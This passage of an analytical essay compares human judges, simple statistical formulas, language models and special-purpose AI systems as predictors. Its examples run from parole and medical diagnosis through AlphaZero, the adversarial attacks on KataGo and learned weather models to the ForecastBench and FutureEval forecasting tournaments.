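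If weighted sums capture everything useful in the judge's predictions, accuracy is G × R_e × R_s. For example, with a match (G) of 0.8, predictability (R_e) of 0.6 and consistency (R_s) of 0.7, the judge's predictions have a correlation of 0.34 with the outcomes. A formula that applies the judge's weights without error has a consistency of 1, so it reaches 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The formula with the best weights reaches 0.60. More than half of the judge's shortfall therefore comes from inconsistency, and the rest from the wrong weights.

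Judges may also notice things that a weighted sum misses, such as a combination of two facts that matters more than either alone. The full equation has a term for this:

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

C is the correlation between the part of the judge's predictions and the part of the outcomes that the two weighted sums leave unexplained. In the example, the two square roots multiply to about 0.57. The judge would need a C of 0.25 to match the copy and 0.46 to match the best formula.

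Real values of C are usually much smaller. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled almost 320,000 judgments from 259 task settings and found an average C of 0.05. The average match was 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Judges reached an average accuracy of 0.55, and copies of them would have reached 0.64. Most of these settings were laboratory tasks, many of them much more predictable than parole or job performance.

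People match the best weights less closely when they have more facts to weigh. The average match was 0.88 with two or three facts and 0.71 with more. Their consistency did not depend on the number of facts, so people with a long list seem to struggle mainly with working out how much each item matters.

A linear model fitted to a judge's own judgments can be more accurate than the judge. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) examined 52 tasks and reported that the model did better in 42, though several of those differences round to zero. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

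Some judges have little inconsistency to remove. In one study, copying weather forecasters did not improve predictions of temperature or rain. In another, clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from an inkblot test, and both groups beat their copies by 0.14 to 0.19. The judges probably used combinations of signs that a weighted sum couldn't represent. Copying a judge is therefore a useful default, but the copy can lose some of the judge's skill.

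### Why rough weights are often good enough

If inconsistency does so much damage, a formula may not need very good weights. Robyn Dawes argued this in 1979 in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. In one of his examples, psychology students predicted other students' first-year graduate grades from ten facts. The average judge reached a correlation of 0.33, and formulas that copied the judges reached 0.50. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60. Weights fitted to the data reached 0.69 on the students used to fit them, but only 0.57 on others.

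Equal weights lose little accuracy when the facts being combined are correlated. Suppose two facts are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5, and the best formula gives one twice the weight of the other. The equal-weight sum then has a correlation of 0.98 with the best sum, because cases that are high on one fact are usually high on the other. If the best formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, the equal-weight predictions have a correlation of 0.59. With a small sample, errors in estimating the "best" weights can easily reduce the correlation by more than that.

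The direction of each weight matters far more than its size. If the formula subtracts the less important fact instead of adding it, its accuracy in the same example falls from 0.59 to 0.11. Someone has to know that having more earlier convictions makes a new offence more likely, and this knowledge is easy to overlook because it is usually obvious.

The scale of the scores matters too, because adding a test score of 600 to a grade average of 3.5 would give the grades almost no influence. The University of Oregon's psychology department multiplied the grade average by 100 before adding it to applicants' test scores. Grove found that plain sums of raw scores did worse than weighted formulas. Differences in scale may be part of the reason, so his result doesn't contradict Dawes.

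A formula can stay accurate when the world changes, despite the common objection that formulas can't adapt. By the same arithmetic, if the right weights drift from two-to-one to equal, the old formula loses about 2% of its accuracy. It would be ruined only if a factor that used to predict better performance began to predict worse performance, and Kuncel and colleagues write that nobody has ever observed such a reversal in hiring research. Their observation applies to jobs whose demands have stayed much the same for decades, and it would be unwise to extend it to a stock market or a new disease.

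### Predicting who will reoffend

Dawes, Faust and Meehl give the example of parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated prisoners on their likely behaviour and risk of future crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions. Within a year, about a quarter of those released had committed a new crime or broken the parole rules. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22.

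The comparison is somewhat unfair to the interviewers, because the outcome data would not show whether they correctly kept the most dangerous people in prison. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this objection too quickly as speculation. Still, the board released 85% of the prisoners, and a useful rating should have distinguished between some of them.

Two later experiments avoided the problem by giving people written cases they could not influence. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, computer scientists at Dartmouth College, used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Online workers read seven facts about each defendant, including age, sex, the charge and earlier offences, and predicted whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years. After each answer they learned whether they were right.

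The average worker was right 62% of the time, and the majority view of 20 workers was right 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 65% of the time on the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as the workers and COMPAS. The similar scores suggest that these records contain little more information that would improve the predictions. When outcomes are hard to predict from the data, even a perfect formula can't be much more accurate than a mediocre judge.

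Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and got nearly the same result under the original conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other sets of records. The gap was widest when participants received no feedback after each answer. Algorithms also did better than people when each case included more facts. The lens model would predict this, since extra facts can make the best formula more accurate while making it harder for a person to find good weights.

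The effect of feedback is more puzzling. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, people improved when researchers told them how the facts were related to the outcome, but learning the outcome of each case made no detectable difference. The two findings may differ because the studies measured accuracy differently. If a judge is too pessimistic about everyone by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change, but the percentage of correct answers does. Suppose 10% of defendants reoffend and a judge predicts that 40% will. At least 30% of the judge's answers must be wrong, however well the judge ranks the defendants. With feedback, the judge would quickly learn that most defendants don't reoffend.

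Courts are closer to the condition without feedback, because a judge may wait years to learn what a defendant did, or may never find out. This makes Lin's results the better guide to practice. But both experiments tested members of the public, so neither measured how well professional judges predict.

### What people contribute

People often have to measure the facts that go into a formula as well as choose them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly, but it could do so only because the pathologists knew what to look for.

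Searching for the facts may also help a judge use them. In tasks with more than three facts, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.62 when judges had to identify or assess the facts themselves, and 0.46 when the researchers supplied them. The tasks differed in other ways, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Still, experiments that give people a finished table probably leave out part of what they are good at.

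Medical diagnosis is the main area where the case for formulas looks weak. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a diagnostic rule and doctors. In 36 comparisons, the two missed a similar proportion of cases among the patients they cleared. In eight, the rule missed a larger proportion. In the other two, it missed a smaller proportion, but only by raising more false alarms.

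Many of the differences come from the cutoff a rule uses to separate sick patients from healthy ones. One of the studies covered 607 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. The Wells score, a points system for this diagnosis, gave quite different results depending on the highest score that counted as safe.

| Method | Patients cleared | Cleared patients who had a clot |
|---|---|---|
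| Doctors' judgment | 73% | 6.3% |
| Wells score of 4 or less | 74% | 5.5% |
| Wells score below 2 | 54% | 4.0% |

With the higher limit, the score did almost exactly what the doctors did. With the lower limit, it missed fewer clots but would have sent many more healthy patients for scans. Which limit is better depends on how much harm a missed clot and an unnecessary scan each do, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

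The doctors in these studies had also examined the patients, and many filled in a form listing the relevant signs, which may have made them more systematic than usual. In one study, a tuberculosis rule caught all 11 infected patients while doctors caught 7, but Sanders and colleagues count their rates of missed cases as similar because 11 patients are too few to establish a difference. They judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The review is good evidence against assuming a formula will beat a doctor, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally good.

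People also have a clear advantage over a formula when they know something that makes it irrelevant. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Adding broken legs to the formula would hardly help, because a fact that turns up once in a thousand cases will appear only about twice in 2,000 records, and the next decisive fact will probably be something else.

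People see too many cases as exceptions to the formula. If a person overrules a formula's yes-or-no answers in a share s of cases and is right in a share q of those, overall accuracy changes by s × (2q − 1). Overruling it in 2% of cases and being right in 95% of those adds 1.8 percentage points, while overruling it in 20% of cases and being right in 40% of those subtracts 4. To improve accuracy, the person must be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with the formula, which is harder than being right in more than half of all cases.

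People have failed this test in several experiments. In one, researchers told participants that a simple rule about team standings would pick baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time. Participants who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. On average, both groups did worse than the rule alone.

Surgeons with access to a scoring system for appendicitis did better than the score alone. In a study of 830 patients, they operated on all 256 who had the disease, whereas the score alone would have missed 10% of them. The rates of false alarms were almost the same. But doctors could examine an appendix only after removing it, and otherwise relied on later medical records. Mild cases that cleared up without surgery could have gone unnoticed, which would make the surgeons look more accurate than they were.

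### Language models as judges and as statisticians

A general-purpose model can take either side in Meehl's comparison. If someone pastes in a description of a defendant and asks for a probability, the model takes the role of the person making the prediction. It has presumably learned from text which facts raise the risk, so it should get the direction of most effects right without seeing any past cases. But it may give different answers to the same case, which would put its consistency below 1.

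Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers can reduce this problem. If a model had the same match, predictability and consistency as the judge in the earlier example, and its errors were independent, averaging ten answers would raise its accuracy from 0.34 to about 0.46. More repetitions could not raise it above 0.48, because the averaged answers would still use the wrong weights. Averaging across different people can improve accuracy more, since their mistaken weights may partly cancel out.

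A model that has a table of past cases and can run code can instead fit a formula and apply it to new cases. The prediction is then mechanical, and the model does the work of a statistician. This should be the better method when there are thousands of past cases. With only a few dozen, the model's general knowledge may be more useful than anything it could estimate from them. The model could also turn interview notes into facts for the formula, or flag the rare case in which a fact the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, should change the prediction. Both tasks used to require a person.

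To find out which approach works best, researchers would need to give the same cases to people, to a language model answering directly and to a fitted formula. The cases must also be absent from the language model's training data. The news organization ProPublica published the Broward County records in 2016, so a language model that predicts those defendants' behaviour well may have been trained on the outcomes.

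## Special-purpose systems for games and weather

A Go position contains everything the players need to know, and the present state of the atmosphere largely determines the weather of the next few days, whereas court records contain little information about what a defendant will do next. Special-purpose systems play Go and forecast the weather extremely well, but they can fail badly on cases that their training didn't cover.

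### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves (Silver, Hubert et al., *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, based on how promising it looks, and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

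The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, follows many lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to good values so far, or that it has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network evaluates the position, and the search uses this value to update the average for every move in that line. The program then chooses a move based on how often the search visited it.

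In training, AlphaZero plays both sides. Each position from a finished game then serves as an example, and training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

where z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), v is the value the network predicted, π is the share of visits the search gave to each move, and p is the network's own probabilities. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60% of its visits, training pushes the network's figure up towards 60%. The search looks further ahead than the network can alone, so it provides a better target. A better network then improves the next search.

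AlphaZero needs no human games because the rules supply every legal move and result, so only computing power limits its practice. It played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person playing ten games a day would need about 240 careers of 50 years each to match that. Generating the games took 5,000 specialized processors.

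### The margin over human champions

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games each of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go against leading programs rather than people. At chess, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish. At shogi, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. At Go, it beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaZero was superhuman through a chain of comparisons. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and programs improved over the next 20 years. In Go, AlphaZero took eight hours to pass the rating of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Such chains are possible because rating systems treat differences in strength as additive. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%, even if the two have never met.

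Direct matches support the conclusion for Go. ELF OpenGo, a program built on AlphaZero's design, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A program with an 86% chance of winning each game would still win 20 in a row about one time in 20. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, is stronger than ELF OpenGo. The margin over professionals has a limit, though, because a professional who starts with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time.

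### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The program won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players, but it lost to human amateurs.

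It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Searching more helped surprisingly little. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million lines per move, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware. The search relies on the network's values, so a serious error in the network can lead to bad moves at any practical search depth.

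People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

The attacker's record also shows that chains of comparisons can mislead. The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so a rating based only on its games with KataGo would put it far above every human player. Ratings are much more reliable among players who are all trying to play well, but showing that a system is superhuman still requires some games against people.

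KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness from December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second repair alternated nine times between training an attacker and training a defender. The third used a different type of network, in case KataGo's type judged the safety of stones from local patterns that are unreliable for large groups.

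| Version of the Go program | Lines searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| With a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 lines per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. Still, the attackers succeeded by making small changes to the shape or position of the ring, which people find about equally easy to handle. These results date from 2024, and later programs may defend better.

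Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself practises the positions its own style leads to, and it may never need to learn how rings differ from other groups. The rules allow any number of ring positions, but self-play does not ensure that enough of them occur.

### What a learned weather model does

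Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models instead use a neural network trained on past weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which takes in two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart. Each snapshot gives 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, on a grid with points at most 28 km apart, for a total of about 87 million numbers.

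The model predicts the same quantities six hours ahead, along with the position, strength and size of any tropical cyclone (the general name for hurricanes and typhoons). It then uses this prediction as input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. Repeating this with random variations produces an ensemble, a set of 50 or more possible forecasts.

Weather forecasting uses numerical inputs, and forecasts can be checked within days, but the supply of training data is limited. Most learned models train on about 40 years of records from a single atmosphere. Those records come from a reanalysis, which uses a physics model to fill the gaps between old observations. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out that most learned models therefore contain physics indirectly.

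A single forecast is usually scored by its average squared error, which favours forecasts that blur the possible outcomes together. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second will hit one of two towns, each equally likely, and the other will stay calm. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of 20 metres per second for both towns always has a total squared error of 800, half as much, even though that outcome cannot happen.

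Ensembles need a different score. The standard one is the average distance between the ensemble's members and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between the members. Lower scores are better, and an ensemble does best on average when its spread matches the true uncertainty, so this score doesn't encourage blurring.

### Where weather models stand in 2026

Learned models now match or beat physics models on most overall scores. GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, beat the leading physics ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The evidence on extreme weather is less settled. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies and found learned models mostly ahead on extreme temperatures and cyclone tracks. Results for extreme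 rain were mixed, and physics models tended to predict the intensity of events better.

WeatherNext Cyclones has since reduced the gap in intensity forecasts. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day track forecasts were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the European ensemble. Its three-day wind speed forecasts were about 4 knots more accurate than those of a specialized American hurricane model. Physics models are still useful, since the existing blend of intensity models beat WeatherNext Cyclones at long range. Combining the two worked better than the blend alone.

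Nearly all these comparisons are with physics simulations, so they provide little evidence about human skill. No person could make a forecast by reading 87 million numbers. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported a rare exception in September. For the second season running, Google DeepMind's model was predicting hurricane tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

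The Center's forecasters consult many models, including WeatherNext Cyclones, which they began using in 2025, so even this does not compare a machine with unaided people. The result suggests that their adjustments and blending did not improve on the best single model, much as people in studies in Meehl's tradition often did worse than a formula they were free to follow. The forecasters' task was harder than it looks in hindsight, because they had to decide how much to trust each model before the season's results were in.

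### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

A learned model might pick up the general behaviour of storms from weak examples and apply it to stronger ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* using FourCastNet, an early learned model that takes little compute to train. They removed from the training data every snapshot with air pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this excluded roughly Categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

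The removal reduced the training data by a quarter, so a second version lost the same amount at random but kept all the strong storms. Two more versions each lost strong storms from only one ocean region. Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
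| A quarter of snapshots, none with strong tropical storms | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms | Strengthening nearly stopped around the strongest level seen in training |
| Strong storms in the western Pacific or North Atlantic only | Partly successful in the region with the missing storms |

When the version trained without strong storms started from a storm already beyond its training range, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Yet it was about as accurate as the other versions for ordinary weather, weaker storms and storm tracks, so someone who checked only average scores would have missed the problem.

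The training data still included winter storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. They didn't help, because temperature contrasts drive those storms, while heat from condensing moisture drives tropical ones. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, even though the training data included none from the test region. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the model did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Storms driven by the same physical process were therefore more useful for training than storms with similar pressures. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies this idea to Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, which a learned model predicted well, probably because comparable storms had occurred elsewhere.

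### Does the limit apply to newer models?

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, reached a similar conclusion without retraining any models. They took learned models that each give a single forecast and tested them on heat, cold and wind beyond the local records in the training data. The European physics model was more accurate at almost every lead time, and the learned models' errors grew as events broke the records by wider margins.

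Larger errors on more extreme days do not prove that a model cannot extrapolate. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 degrees. The best single forecast is the average, 38, but it is two degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 40. Even a perfect forecast of the average falls further short as the days selected become more extreme. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, raised this objection and tested four learned ensembles instead. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18–34% better on record heat than the European physics ensemble. Results for wind were mixed.

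For heat far beyond the old record, the advantage grew to 55–62%, but only 28 such cases occurred. In those cases, one of the best learned ensembles did 18% worse than the physics ensemble. Its overall lead came from fewer false alarms, since the physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is a different skill from predicting an unprecedented heatwave. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) adds stronger support from weather stations, whose measurements come from neither kind of model. Learned ensembles adapted to current operational data were clearly ahead there too, including on records.

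These findings correct Zhang and colleagues' conclusions more than Sun and colleagues'. A local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so a model's global training data may include something like it. Sun and colleagues removed comparable tropical storms worldwide from the training data. They tested every version of their model on the same storms and scored them the same way, so neither the choice of cases nor the score can explain the difference between versions. But their experiment covers only one older model that gives single forecasts, and nobody has published the same test on a modern ensemble.

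Recent successes with cyclones don't fill that gap. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones, and the two in operational use had a larger advantage over the physics ensemble near cyclones than across the globe. Alet and colleagues likewise argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning handles extremes badly. But they trained WeatherNext Cyclones on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, and they credit those records with overcoming the shortage of extreme cases. This shows that more relevant examples can improve a model's forecasts of extremes, but a model may still be unable to forecast them well without such examples.

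In both Go and weather, numerical inputs and extensive practice did not guarantee that a system could handle unfamiliar cases of the same task. Developers can often supply the cases missing from training, since the rules of Go can produce any legal position and a physics model can simulate storms stronger than any on record, but they first have to find out which cases are missing. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its trouble with rings until Wang's team trained a program to look for weaknesses.

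## Forecasting tournaments that separate data questions from judgment questions

A weather model forecasts one kind of event from one kind of record. In forecasting tournaments, each AI system answers questions about share prices, elections, wars and company announcements, so the results can show whether these systems do better relative to people on questions with a long numerical record.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs FutureEval, in which bots compete with ten professional forecasters. The bots are programs that research a question and submit a forecast without human help, usually by calling a general-purpose model. Both tournaments include questions with plenty of relevant data and questions with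 little. All the answers can be checked once the date in the question has passed, so checkability can't explain a difference in results between the two kinds.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

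If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, so forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. The second term is larger for events closer to even odds, and even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on a fair coin toss. The scores of forecasters who answered different questions therefore aren't directly comparable.

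ForecastBench converts the Brier score into an index from 0 to 100 by taking its square root, subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50.

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters using a head-to-head score, 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. If the bots said 0.7, the professionals said 0.6 and the event happened, the score is 15.4 in the bots' favour. If the event didn't happen, the bots gave the actual outcome 0.3 and the professionals gave it 0.4, so the score is −28.8. For a question with a numerical answer, each side submits a curve showing how likely it thinks each value is, and the score compares the heights of the two curves at the true value.

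The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one side gave it 1% and the other 10%, the head-to-head gap is 230 points, 15 times the gap between forecasts of 60% and 70%. Under the Brier score, the first gap is only about two and a half times as large as the second.

### Dataset and market questions on ForecastBench

Half the questions in each round of ForecastBench are dataset questions. A program generates them by filling in templates with data from published series, such as counts of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia figures. A typical question asks whether a figure will be higher on a later date. The other half are market questions, taken from four platforms where people were already forecasting or betting on them.

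The organizers expected AI to have an advantage on the dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) explains that these questions involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates (how often something has happened in comparable past cases). Market questions often require judgment about new, one-off events.

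AI systems caught up on dataset questions first, then on market questions. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on both. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, and by mid-July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores dataset questions only. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI became the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning.

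The delay between the two milestones was short, and the recorded dates may overstate it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, dates the market-question milestone to 29 June. Cassi's entry is labelled 10 May, and ForecastBench makes new entries wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, so 29 June was probably the first day the entry could appear there. A system that could match superforecasters on market questions seems to have existed by the month AI matched them on dataset questions.

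"Parity" is also a weak claim. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. But a small sample can make very different forecasters statistically indistinguishable, and the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 questions. The Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

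The two categories also overlap. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate records help a great deal in answering both. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The comparison shows what happens when the share of data-rich questions falls, but it doesn't test judgment alone.

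### A human baseline from 2024

Thirty-nine superforecasters made the human forecasts on ForecastBench in July 2024, and nobody has updated them. In the two years since, AI entries using newer models have answered other questions.

To compare the two groups, the organizers adjust for difficulty. On a market question, they take the forecaster's squared error and subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative score means they beat the market. This is a reasonable way to compare people who answered different questions, provided that beating the market is about equally hard on each set. Dominus found that the average entry does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so the difficulty is not quite equal,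 but the superforecasters' mix of questions gave them almost no advantage from this.

The published index can still mislead when scores from different months are compared. To turn an adjusted score into an index, ForecastBench first adds back the market's average error across all questions, which rose by 37% between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index on market questions therefore fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their lead over the market had changed. Cassi's August index of 76.6 is higher than the superforecasters' 75.6 for that month, but it isn't comparable with their April index of 80.3.

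AI entries still improved relative to the market between April and August. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the best AI entry scored 75.8 on market questions in April. The market price on the due date would have scored 76.3, higher than any AI entry. In August, that price would have scored 72.3, more than four points below the AI entry Cassi.

Good Judgment also complains that the test didn't show superforecasters at their best. They faced many questions under severe time pressure and didn't work in teams, although earlier research had found that teams of superforecasters outperform individuals. About eight people forecast each question, compared with 16 or more in even a small commercial project. These are fair objections to a claim that AI has matched the best people can do, but they matter less when comparing AI with skilled people working mostly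 alone, which is how people make many forecasts.

Another problem is that the templates and sources for dataset questions are now public, so a developer can build a system for exactly these series, whereas the superforecasters saw them without warning. Early results on the preliminary leaderboard were also unstable. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had dropped below them by mid-April as more questions resolved.

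The Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles of a numerical answer instead of a yes-or-no probability. New human forecasts would remove most of the extrapolation, but they would address Good Judgment's complaint only if the forecasters can work together and revise their answers.

### Market prices in the prompt

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from the day it assembled the questions, ten days before forecasts were due. That price summarizes the judgment of everyone who has traded or forecast on the question, so a system that receives it doesn't have to turn news and history into a probability from scratch.

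Some models copied the market prices they were shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Copying works fairly well because prediction markets are reasonably accurate, but it doesn't show how the model would forecast without a market.

ForecastBench has run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes typically made the forecasts worse. These models lack the research tools of the leading entries, so the results can't be extended to a system like Cassi's. But they show that a respectable score on market questions may come almost entirely from other people's judgment.

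Dominus tested 527 entries against the market in August 2026 and found that 442 were significantly worse. The test used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore fall short too. A fairer comparison is with the score of 70.9 that such an entry would get. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below 70.9, so three-quarters of them added nothing measurable to the price in the prompt.

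Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to demonstrably beating the newer price. Each would pass an ordinary significance test, but with 527 entries some will pass by luck, and neither result remains significant after correcting for that. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument works for the superforecasters, who are the only human experts in the comparison, but is much weaker for Cassi's system. The Institute named that system in July because it topped the leaderboard, and most of the questions behind that ranking were presumably still in the August data. Ruling out luck would require new questions.

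A high correlation with the price doesn't prove copying either. About half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will give similar answers on those. Systems with web access could also have looked up a newer price. People rely on prices too, and one superforecaster explained a forecast by saying "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

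Using the market price is sensible for someone who needs an accurate probability, but many of the questions that decision-makers care about have no market. Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and wrote that the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but a 90% forecast adds only 0.01 to the Brier score in that case, so one such decision is very little evidence.

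Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a more recent comparison, using forecasts from the day before the November elections. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, with Alaska still undecided. The 16 races are not fully independent tests. Superforecasters were more confident than the market of Democratic wins in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three, so one correct view about the national mood could explain much of the lead. The comparison did not include AI.

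People who build AI forecasters report much larger successes against markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one company's founder says its system turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Trading profits are a demanding test in principle, because a system can't earn them by copying the market price. But founders whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it, so a few such stories can't show how AI traders do on average.

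### FutureEval by type of question

Metaculus' *FutureEval* combines a leaderboard of models, tournaments for bots and a human baseline. It avoids the problem of old human forecasts because professional forecasters answer some of the bots' questions every season. The bots can't see the professionals' answers.

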